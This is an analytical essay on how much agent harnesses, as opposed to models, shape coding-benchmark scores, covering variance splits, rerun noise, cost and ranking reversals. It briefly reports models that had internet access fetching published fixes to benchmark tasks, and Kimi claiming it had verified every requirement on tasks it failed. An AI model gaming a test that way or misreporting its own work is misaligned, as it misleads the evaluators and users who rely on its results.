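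Both averages include the interaction. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves that this happens in any balanced grid. Apart from rounding, 18.48 is a harness term of 16.7 plus an interaction of 1.8, and 2.37 is a model term of 0.6 plus the same 1.8, so about three quarters of what the ratio counts as model variance is interaction. Removing the interaction from both averages would raise the ratio to about 30, so the published figure understates how much larger the harness term is than the model term.

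However, the harness term is the same for all models that share a harness, so it cannot change their ranking by itself. GPT-5.4 leads GLM-5.1 by 0.83 points on average. In the full harness, the interaction is −0.56 for GPT-5.4 and +2.28 for GLM-5.1, so GPT-5.4's lead becomes 0.83 − 0.56 − 2.28 = −2.0 points. The 5.06 points that the full harness adds to every model cancel out. If a better version of that harness raised all three models by another ten points, the published ratio would rise to about 31 and every ranking would stay the same.

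The relevant number for comparing these models is the interaction of 1.8, which is about three times the model term of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that a ranking describes the models only if the interaction is small compared with the model variance. The large interaction in their grid, rather than the ratio of 7.80, supports their advice not to trust a ranking of these three models from a single harness.

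### How the design shaped the ratio

The ratio also depends heavily on which models and harnesses are in the grid. Zhang and colleagues picked these three models because they had similar scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That choice fits the thesis, which covers only comparable models, but it also made a small variance across models likely. If Kimi K2.6 had scored ten points lower in every harness, the average variance across models would have been about 31 instead of 2.37, which is larger than the variance across harnesses, still 18.48.

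The minimal harness has the opposite effect. The team built it as a weak baseline, without retries, compaction or checks, so including it widens the gap between the harness averages. With only the improved and full harnesses in the grid, the ratio falls from 7.80 to about 3.3, which still means the harness matters more than the model.

The three harnesses also form a sequence, each adding features to the last, and every step up helped every model. By contrast, neither Codex nor Claude Code is a stripped-down version of the other, and their makers trained models to work in them. A grid of native harnesses could plausibly have a smaller harness effect and a larger interaction between harness and model, which would make models harder to rank.

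Zhang and colleagues are careful about some of this. They claim only that harness variance can exceed model variance under controlled conditions, not that 7.80 is universal. They admit that "comparable" has no firm definition and that harnesses affect the leaderboard they used to choose models. They also note that there is no standard measure of how different two harnesses are, so the harness variance depends on which ones a team samples.

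They say that a grid of comparable models on long tasks would refute the thesis if the average variance across models exceeded the average variance across harnesses. But as Wang and colleagues show, the interaction between model and harness adds equally to both averages, so it cannot affect which is larger. The thesis could therefore fail this test even if model rankings reversed from one harness to the next, or pass it even if every ranking stayed the same.

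### Wider comparisons

Other studies also report large harness effects. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in six harnesses on 106 office, data and programming tasks. Averaged over the models, the NanoBot harness scored 76.2 and OpenClaw scored 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points. The score multiplies task completion by another model's rating of how well the agent worked, but the gap is still 21.6 points for completion alone.

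This gap is between harness averages, so it is a reason to prefer NanoBot for such tasks but not evidence that the ranking of models changes between harnesses. Yao and colleagues present their results as descriptive and do not claim to isolate the cause of the gap. They also found that stronger models tended to vary less between harnesses. This counts against the claim that upgrading the model does nothing for error recovery, and it suggests that gaps of this size may shrink for frontier models.

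An earlier project shows both kinds of effect. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, some of them in two harnesses. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialized SWE-agent beat a general-purpose harness in 11 of 12 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues cite scores from this leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose harness (falling from 68% to 34% and from 46% to 12%, respectively). Claude therefore led GPT-5 by 22 points in both harnesses. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so its position relative to the other two changed. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found a clearer interaction, with Claude models doing better in a harness called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models doing better in one called SeeAct.

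*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model matters roughly three times as much as the harness, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. Its benchmark consists of professional projects that experts had already completed, in fields from finance to manufacturing. GPT-5.5 fully solved between 19.1% and 24.0% of the public tasks across five harnesses, a spread of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.7's results varied by 7.2 points across three harnesses. With the harness fixed to OpenClaw, the results of twelve models varied by 16.8 points. GPT-5.5 did best, at 21.1%, and Grok 4.3 did worst, at 4.3%.

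Twelve models will usually span a wider range than three or five harnesses, and these twelve include weak models that the thesis excludes. But the three models that Zhang and colleagues treated as comparable also differ widely here. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 solved 20.5% of tasks, GLM-5.1 11.5% and Kimi K2.6 9.2%. Models that tie on one coding leaderboard may not tie on other work.

The benchmark's main results also contain a large harness effect that the comparison of spreads leaves out. It appears in the pass rates of three models in the harnesses they share and in their vendors' own harnesses. ALE-Claw is the team's simplified version of OpenClaw.

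| Model | OpenClaw | ALE-Claw | Cursor | Native harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.1% | 23.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.5% | 11.8% | not run | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.1% | 18.4% | 20.4% | 13.2% |

GPT-5.4's score varies by 13.3 points between harnesses, almost as much as scores vary between the twelve models. It beats Claude Opus 4.7 by 5.4 points in OpenClaw and loses to it by 6.6 in ALE-Claw. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 in every harness, by margins ranging from 0.3 points in Cursor to 6.0 in OpenClaw. Sun and colleagues repeated only some of these runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

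Results from larger grids are equally mixed. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of eight models and four harnesses across 54 benchmarks, and the model effects span a range 5.2 times as wide as the harness effects. But its models run from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, a much wider range of ability than the thesis allows. In Wang and colleagues' grid of five open models and five harnesses on medical tasks, the harness and its interaction with the model together explain about a quarter of the variance, and the model and differences between reruns explain the rest. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, supports Zhang and colleagues. Moving the model HY4 from one harness to another added 11.0 points, while two changes of model within a fixed harness changed the score by 5.1 and 6.0 points.

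These results don't contradict one another, because each team sampled different models, harnesses and tasks. There is no general answer to whether the harness matters more than the model, but for any given pair of models, one can answer the narrower question of whether the interaction between model and harness is large enough to reverse their ranking.

### The Harness Card and the two-by-two grid

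Zhang and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a Harness Card, a structured description of the harness in seven layers. They use their own full harness as the example.

| Layer | What it covers | Entry for the full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, and its limits | Isolated container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | Available tools and the form of errors | Relevant tools only, short descriptions, structured errors |
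| Context | What the model sees and remembers | 32,000 tokens, summaries, five retrieved steps |
| Scheduling | Retries, stopping and recovery | Three attempts, return to any of three saved states |
| Observability | What the harness records | Full logs, ten saved states |
| Verification | Checks on the work | Self-checks, output validation, detection of odd behaviour |
| Governance | Permissions | A list of approved actions |

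The card would make scores easier to reproduce and let readers see when two models ran under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues also say that comparing two cards would help show whether a gap comes from the model, the harness or their interaction. A card can suggest causes, but it can't show how many points each difference accounts for. It also has no field for whether a model was trained in the harness, which the experiments on fine-tuned models suggest can matter a lot.

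The smallest grid the paper accepts for measuring the effects has two models in two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment, scoring and stopping rules throughout. The harnesses must differ in something likely to affect stability, drift or lag, such as how they shorten the history. An evaluator would report both kinds of variance, their ratio, the number of reversals and partial eta-squared, which is the interaction's sum of squares divided by the total of that quantity and the variation between reruns. Calculating it requires at least two runs per pairing, because with only one, an interaction can't be separated from chance. The cost need not be prohibitive, since all 18 runs of the nine-cell grid cost about $216.

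One objection is that evaluators could agree on a standard harness. Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed harness as a valid way to compare models if the evaluator discloses it and readers treat the ranking as specific to it. They argue against a standard harness because any choice suits some models better than others, vendors have commercial reasons to keep their harnesses different, and fixing one would forgo the gains from improving it. The first reason is the strongest, and it rests on interactions like those in their grid and in the SWE-bench Pro scores they cite. Forgoing gains hurts product developers but doesn't prevent a fair comparison of models.

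Another objection is that customers use a model and harness together, so splitting the credit between them is artificial. Zhang and colleagues agree when it comes to deployment, but reply that people read leaderboards as rankings of models, and such a ranking has to isolate what the model contributes. That answers the objection for the average effects, which a grid can assign to either the model or the harness, but not for the interaction between them. When a vendor has trained a model for its own harness, the extra points from that fit belong to the pair, and whether to count them depends on whether the reader is choosing a product or studying a model.

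## The rerun test: seven models in three harnesses

Rerunning an unchanged agent can change its score by more than some of the leads in the nine-cell grid. Liu and Han therefore asked whether moving a model to a different harness changes its results any more than rerunning it in the same one.

The rerun test covered seven models on SWE-bench Verified, each run in unmodified versions of Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Five of the models had reruns in all three harnesses, and the other two had reruns in at least one. The test excluded eight tasks because they need a public web service. Of the remaining 492, the hard set is the 45 that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, and the large set is the other 447. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four attempted the large set.

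The agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Liu and Han discarded those runs because internet access would have helped some models far more than others.

The table gives the number of hard tasks each model passed, out of 45 unless otherwise stated. Multiple numbers in a cell are results from separate runs.

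| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 of 44 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

No harness wins overall. Across the seven models, the three harnesses' average scores are within 1.5 points of one another, and all the differences are within the margin of error. The median flip rate was 13% both for a rerun and for a change of harness. Changing the model while keeping the harness flipped 26%.

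The harnesses didn't seem to be reliably better at particular tasks, either. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked at tasks where, in both the first run and the rerun, one harness in a pair succeeded and the other failed. The same harness succeeded both times on five tasks and the result reversed on seven, about what chance would produce. The agents also edited much the same files regardless of harness.

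Equal flip rates are weak evidence against small effects, though. With 45 tasks, each flipped task changes the flip rate by 2.2 points, so a harness that reliably raised a model's score by two or three points would barely affect the flip rate. A better test for effects of that size is to compare the difference in scores between harnesses with how much scores vary by chance.

### From flip rate to margin of error

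The flip rate gives that amount directly. Suppose a model passes a certain task with probability p. Two runs disagree on the task if one passes and the other fails, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), exactly half of that. Averaged over N tasks, the variance of the pass rate is therefore half the flip rate f, divided by N:

standard deviation of one run ≈ √(f / 2N)

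standard deviation of the difference between two runs ≈ √(f / N)

The formulas assume that luck on one task is independent of luck on the next, but an overloaded server could violate that assumption. They also cover only the variation between reruns, not the error from using benchmark tasks that may not represent programming in general.

At a flip rate of 13%, a single run's score has a standard deviation of 3.8 points on 45 tasks and 1.2 points on the 445 tasks the team could score in the large set. The flip rate depends on the model. Liu and Han cite ten reruns by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus on SWE-bench Verified, whose scores had a standard deviation above 1.5 points. On 500 tasks, that implies a flip rate above 22%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a flip rate of only 6 to 8% on the large set.

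A test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 standard deviations. With one run per harness on 445 tasks, that is roughly five points, and Liu and Han's exact calculation gives 5.2. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 2,500 attempts per harness, or five runs of a 500-task benchmark.

Differences are much harder to detect on 45 tasks. Two runs disagree on only about six tasks, and the usual paired test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance. Liu and Han calculate that a 13-point difference would be missed half the time, and that a difference of any size would be detected less than 80% of the time.

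The same arithmetic weakens most of the model comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' nine-cell grid, which had 100 tasks and two runs per cell. If we assume its flip rate was also 13%, the difference between two cells has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a lead must reach about five points to stand out from chance. Only one of the nine gaps between models in the same harness is that large; the other eight are three points or less. Scores rose by 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full harness, well above that threshold.

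Chance also inflates each part of the grid's variance. At this flip rate, noise alone would produce a model term of about 0.7 squared points and an interaction of about 1.4, while the measured values are 0.6 and 1.8. The grid still shows that its harnesses differ, but most of its interaction could be noise, and its reversals aren't good evidence that the models' true order changes. The noise in the interaction would be 0.8 at a flip rate of 7% and 2.2 at 20%, which is more than the 1.8 measured.

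### The large set

These are the pass rates on the large set. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 cover the 391 tasks it completed in all three harnesses.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

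Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scores 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This interval rules out an average difference of two points, even though mini-SWE-agent is a small harness and Claude Code is a full commercial product.

When comparing models, the average difference between harnesses matters less than how much that difference varies from model to model. The Qwen models score 1.8 and 1.4 points lower in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 score 1.6 and 2.0 points higher. If these differences are real, moving from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code would widen Opus's lead over Qwen3.6 by nearly four points. The evidence that the effect of the harness varies by model is borderline (p = 0.06).

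The four models rank in the same order in every harness, but the gaps between them vary. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads Qwen3.8-27B by 2.5 points in mini-SWE-agent, 5.2 in Claude Code and 13.5 in OpenCode.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's results also show how a single run can mislead. In the first run on the large set, its scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, its score in mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points lower than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap is 1.8 points and no longer significant.

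Liu and Han ran the same model on two other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the results rule out a difference of more than two points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### Where the harness did matter

The 13.5-point gap comes mostly from OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B, where it trails the other two harnesses by eight to nine points. The likely cause is OpenCode's cap of 32,000 tokens per response, because this model sometimes reasons for longer than that before acting. The cap cut off the final response in 34 of 447 attempts. All but one of those attempts failed, and 32 of them left the code untouched. Claude Code prompts the model to continue after a cutoff, and only one of the 52 attempts that hit its cap ended there. Leaving out the tasks on which a harness hit a limit roughly halves OpenCode's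 deficit.

Two follow-up experiments support this explanation but don't settle it. Raising OpenCode's cap to 131,000 tokens on the 73 affected tasks increased its passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts (p = 0.076). Liu and Han also added Claude Code's continuation prompt to OpenCode and reran 41 tasks that had failed after a response was cut off or without any code being changed. The pass rate was 63% with the prompt and 59% without it. Since all 41 tasks had failed the first time, the 59% shows that whether a run hits the cap depends partly on chance.

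With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode is ahead instead. It passed 27 tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. That is a lead of 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. Liu and Han identify no mechanism for this lead. On the large set, it shrinks to under two points.

That pairing produces a reversal between two models. HY4-Preview beats DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 10 points in mini-SWE-agent, ties with it in Claude Code and loses to it by 10 in OpenCode, averaging each model's two runs. By the noise formula each of those leads is about 2.6 standard deviations, though this is the most extreme of many possible comparisons, so some of it is probably luck. (Experiments on other kinds of task have found larger reversals.)

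The effect of a model's settings can also depend on the harness. With the reasoning it writes before answering turned off, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the hard set in mini-SWE-agent, but two to three points higher in Claude Code and OpenCode. Only the drop in mini-SWE-agent was statistically significant, and only barely.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the native harness

Claude Opus 5.5 is the most useful of the seven for judging frontier models, and one of the three harnesses, Claude Code, is made by the same company, Anthropic. Claude Code connects to other companies' models through a compatibility layer that might reduce their performance. All three harnesses used Anthropic's own interface for Opus 5.5, so any benefit from running it in Claude Code should have shown up in its results.

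There is no sign of a lead for Claude Code on the hard set. On the 391 tasks from the large set, Claude Code passed 372, OpenCode 365 and mini-SWE-agent 364. Claude Code's two-point lead there isn't significant after correction, and the 90% intervals run from zero to four points.

The model's strength limits this comparison. It passed 358 of the 391 tasks in all three harnesses and failed 15 in all three, so only 18 tasks distinguish the harnesses. A harder benchmark could show a larger difference, and even a four-point difference could determine which of two leading models ranks higher. An evaluator who moved Claude out of its native harness can't assume from these results that its score didn't drop.

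An experiment with the earlier Claude Opus 5 suggests that Claude models depend little on their vendor's editing tools. Without those tools in Claude Code, the model edited through the shell and passed 36 and 37 of the hard tasks in two runs. With them, it passed 36, 35 and 35 in three runs. Liu and Han did not test any GPT model or use Codex, so they have no comparable result for the patch tool that OpenAI trained its models to use.

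They also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own harness, where it passed 21 hard tasks, within the range of its results in the other three harnesses. An earlier version of their paper, which Dickson reported on in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (2026), concluded that a vendor's own harness "buys no score advantage". One run on 45 tasks can't support that conclusion, and the current version makes a narrower claim.

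### The same score at several times the cost

Cost differs more clearly than accuracy. Liu and Han priced every attempt at the vendor's list price. The table shows the average cost per attempt on the hard set, in US dollars for Claude Opus 5.5 and yuan for the rest.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.97, 1.06 | 0.56, 0.52 | 1.81, 2.09 | 3.2, 4.0 |
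| HY4-Preview | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.41, 1.63 | 2.86, 2.42 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.08 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in passes from the more expensive harness. Claude Code cost more mainly because it sends more text at each step, including its long preamble and, as far as Liu and Han can infer, the model's earlier reasoning. But the harness with the shortest preamble, mini-SWE-agent, isn't always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps there and 104 in Claude Code, and because the history is resent at each step, it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent.

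*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a much larger gap in token use. Vats and Golev ran two models once each on 50 command-line tasks in OpenCode, OpenHands and Goose, another open-source harness. Each model's pass rate varied by at most eight points across the harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The small difference in pass rates fits Liu and Han's results, but the 40-fold difference in token use is doubtful.

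Goose's figures work out to roughly 550 to 750 tokens per turn, far too few for a harness that sends the model a growing conversation each time. Goose reports only a total, so it probably counts something different. Vats and Golev accept that differences in token counting may contribute to the gap but still call the ratio robust. OpenCode and OpenHands report tokens the same way, and the gap between them is 1.4 times for one model and 1.8 times for the other.

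Better support comes from a study at Berkeley and Arena, a company that runs a public model leaderboard. As PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026) describes, Pan, Yang and colleagues ran seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in Claude Code, Codex and a small open-source harness called Pi. Each model-harness pair made three attempts at each of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the team used one fixed price list. The same model cost up to five times as much in one harness as in another, while its success rate hardly changed.

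Tunguz (2026), in *The Harness Margin Opportunity*, checked the success rates in the published data. Of 42 comparisons between harnesses with the model held fixed, one was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or so expected by chance. But with 90 attempts per pairing on each benchmark, the study could detect only differences of around 15 points or more, so it could have missed a five-point advantage from a native harness. The cost result is much firmer. Each task that GPT-5.6 Sol solved cost $1.54 in Claude Code and $0.44 in Pi.

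In other tests, the cost gap ranges from about twofold to thirtyfold. In imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a solved task costs between $0.35 and $0.70, depending on the combination of harness and model. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* covers 22 harnesses and five models. With the same model, the most expensive harness cost 1.8 to 5.0 times as much as the cheapest, and the best-value harness was different for each model. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as Pi at similar success rates, because it sent a longer preamble and took more turns.

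### Why an equal token budget isn't neutral

Because harnesses use such different numbers of tokens, one possible way to make the comparison fairer is to give each the same number. Liu and Han tried this on a finished run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first on the large set, by counting an attempt as a failure if its output exceeded a common limit. Without the limit, the three harnesses had scored within 0.2 points of one another in that run.

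With the limit set at the median output of about 7,900 tokens, Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. This ranking matches the order of the model's median output in each harness, from shortest to longest (6,400, 7,300 and 9,900 tokens). A limit on input would instead penalize long preambles, so the choice of unit partly determines which harness scores highest. The three runs differed in cost by only about 3% per attempt.

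No agent in this exercise knew about the limit, and one that did might have worked more economically. A budget is reasonable for measuring efficiency, meaning what a buyer gets for a given sum, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do needs limits loose enough that few runs reach them.

### The machine and the context window

Some apparent differences between models or harnesses come from the processor and memory available to them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different processor and memory allowances. The score was six points higher with no limit than with the benchmark's recommended resources strictly enforced.

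Extra resources, up to three times the recommended allowance, mainly served to prevent crashes and didn't detectably change the score. Above three times, the score rose by almost four points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was solving tasks it couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing many software packages, which exhausts a small machine's memory before they have written any code, while others do the mathematics with Python's standard library. A tight memory limit therefore penalizes some models more than others, just as a harness can.

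On SWE-bench the effect was smaller, with five times the memory adding 1.54 points. Repeating a run on the same machine can't reveal this kind of error, because every repeat has the same limits. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences under three points unless the configurations are documented and matched.

Memory of another kind, the model's context window, largely determines how much a harness can help. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of a single harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In the plain version, the conversation grew until it filled the window and the run stopped. The other version shortened old tool results as the window filled, and told the model to change course when it was repeating itself. These are the numbers of tasks that a Qwen3.6 model solved:

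| Context window | Plain version | Managed version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | +17.2 points |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | +6.5 points |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | −0.6 points |

Each version ran only once per window size, but chance can't explain the result in the smallest window, where the managed version solved 34 tasks that the plain version failed and the plain version solved 5 that the managed version failed. The comparison doesn't show which of the changes helped, and the plain version is a weak baseline because it stops as soon as the window is full.

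The size of the benefit also depended on the model. Lewis ran three other models in the smallest window. Compared with the plain version, the managed version helped Devstral solve 31 more tasks, Qwen3.8 22 more and Nemotron 9 more. Qwen3.8 led Devstral by ten tasks in the plain version and by one in the managed version.

Leading models have far larger context windows, and SWE-bench tasks rarely fill them, which helps explain why Liu and Han found so little difference between harnesses. Even on SWE-bench, mini-SWE-agent, which does no compaction, overflowed Qwen3.8-27B's 131,000-token window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks in one run. This probably lowered its score only slightly, because the other two harnesses also failed on eight of those 11. On jobs that take a model many hours, most runs may outgrow the window, so a tie between harnesses on SWE-bench is weak evidence that they would tie on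 those longer jobs.

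## Sixty-six pairings in which model rankings reverse

On tasks harder than SWE-bench's, changing the harness can widen the gap between two leading models by far more than a rerun would. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses (OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, Pi and openJiuwen) on three benchmarks, for 60 combinations. GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code add six more. openJiuwen is a framework for building agents, which the team, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, used to build its own coding agent.

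TUA-Bench has 120 general terminal tasks, each with a 40-minute limit. ALE-CLI has 99 professional tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*, most with a two-hour limit. The team also used 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 and allowed eight hours for each. All the models ran at high reasoning effort, and the harnesses mostly ran with default settings.

### Claude and GPT on Terminal-Bench 4

The pass rates on Terminal-Bench 4 are below. The last column covers only the two models that also ran in Codex or Claude Code.

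| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Codex or Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | not run |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | not run |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | not run |
| Claude minus GPT | +7.94 | −17.46 | −30.16 | −12.70 | −6.35 |

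In OpenHands, Claude passes 36 of 63 tasks and GPT passes 31, so Claude leads by 7.94 percentage points. In Pi, Claude passes 19 and GPT passes 38, so Claude trails by 30.16 points. Claude's 17 fewer passes and GPT's 7 additional ones shift the gap by 24 tasks, or 38.1 points, in GPT's favor.

Each task counts only once in these scores, and the team did not measure how much they vary between reruns. The noise formula from the rerun test gives a rough estimate. If the flip rate is again 13%, the difference between two scores on 63 tasks has a standard deviation of √(0.13 / 63), or 4.5 points. The 38-point shift involves four scores, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large, or 6.4 points. The shift is about six times that. Terminal-Bench may well have a higher flip rate than SWE-bench, but even at the maximum of 50%, where every task would be a coin toss, the shift would be about three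 standard deviations.

Claude's lead in OpenHands is much less certain. It is five tasks, or 1.7 standard deviations, and would be only 1.4 standard deviations at a flip rate of 20%. The results are strong evidence that the gap between the two models depends on the harness and that GPT is ahead in Pi, but weaker evidence that Claude is truly ahead in OpenHands, which must also be true for the rankings to reverse.

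On the other two benchmarks, Claude also loses points relative to GPT when both models move from OpenHands to Pi: 11.4 on TUA-Bench and 7.5 on ALE-CLI.

The variance of the 20 Terminal-Bench scores from the four shared harnesses splits very differently from that of Zhang and colleagues' nine-cell grid. The model accounts for 295 squared points, the interaction for 33 and the harness for 6. The model term is large because Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved so few tasks. At a flip rate of 13%, noise would produce about 6 of the interaction's 33 squared points. The harness averages are close together, from 27.9% in Pi to 34.6% in openJiuwen. Most of a harness's effect on scores depends on the model, so an evaluator couldn't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to every score from Pi.

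### The native pairings

Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of the three benchmarks, and Codex was not GPT's best on any of them. The table compares each native harness with the other four.

| Native pairing | Benchmark | Native score | Best other harness | Average of other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Claude Code | TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 65.4 (openJiuwen) | 61.9 |
| Claude in Claude Code | ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 53.1 (OpenHands) | 49.5 |
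| Claude in Claude Code | Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 57.1 (OpenHands) | 40.9 |
| GPT in Codex | TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 66.4 (openJiuwen) | 64.3 |
| GPT in Codex | ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 58.5 (Pi) | 54.5 |
| GPT in Codex | Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 60.3 (Pi) | 54.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a vendor's own harness isn't reliably the best one for its model. That's true of these scores, but beating the best of four other harnesses is a hard test, because the best of four noisy scores is partly lucky. Even if all five harnesses suited GPT equally well, there would be about a 51% chance (0.8³) that Codex didn't come first on any of the three benchmarks. The average of the other four is a fairer comparison. By that measure Codex is an ordinary harness for GPT, with scores between 0.6 points below the average and 1.8 points above it, while Claude Code is 5 to 8 points above the average for Claude.

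DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek Harness is also a native pairing, although the team does not list it as one. Of the four harnesses, DeepSeek Harness produced the model's lowest scores on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI and its highest on Terminal-Bench 4, where the model passed six tasks.

### What happened in the transcripts

To find out why the scores differ, the team examined ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs, each with the same model attempting the same task in OpenHands and in Pi. The runs contained 192 signs of failure that the model could have acted on, and the model began the response itself in 180 of them. Its most common response was to diagnose or patch the fault, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. The outcome of a run usually depended on whether the harness returned the failure in a form the model could use.

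Pi's shell has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes blocks the run. On TUA-Bench, Kimi had to move a text box in an image and started the image editor GIMP without the command that closes it. In Pi, GIMP waited for input until the 40-minute deadline, so Kimi never got another turn. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the shell stopped waiting after 300 seconds and returned a timeout message. Kimi then worked out the cause, found that GIMP had already saved the image, and passed. Across TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4, 34 Pi runs ended in a command that never returned. GPT sets its own time limit on 56 to 67% of its shell calls in Pi, which may be one reason it does well there.

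OpenHands has a repetition detector that ends a run when the model keeps repeating a failing action. It ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi was sending the same edit request without its required content. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. On one task, Kimi completed a design in OpenHands but repeated a malformed edit four times, and the detector stopped the run before Kimi wrote any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

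Harnesses also differ in what they do when a model's reply hits the output cap. Pi ends the run. OpenHands continues, and openJiuwen prompts the model to continue and keeps its partial reasoning. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero. Liu and Han found the same difference between OpenCode and Claude Code.

These mechanisms fit Kimi's results better than Claude's. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. But the team doesn't break down the hanging commands by model, so the transcripts explain little of the 38-point shift. Claude's Terminal-Bench runs cost $1,277 in Pi and $815 in OpenHands, so Claude probably didn't lose 17 tasks mainly because Pi ended its runs early.

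### Weak model or faulty harness?

Li and colleagues attribute some of these failures to model habits that should be trained out and others to harness defaults that are easy to fix. The model habits include Kimi's incomplete edit requests and its approval of its own unfinished work. Of the 45 Terminal-Bench tasks Kimi failed in openJiuwen, it ended 35 by reporting that it had verified every requirement. openJiuwen prompts the model to check all requirements before finishing, but this did not decide the outcome of any matched run that the team read. The harness defaults include the missing time limit and the abrupt end after a truncated reply.

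Whether an evaluator should repair a harness fault depends on the purpose of the comparison. Anyone who buys an agent built on Pi gets Pi's shell unmodified, so a test of products should leave the fault in. A researcher comparing models, or measuring the most a model can do, should add a time limit, because a run where the model never received the error is poor evidence about whether it could have recovered.

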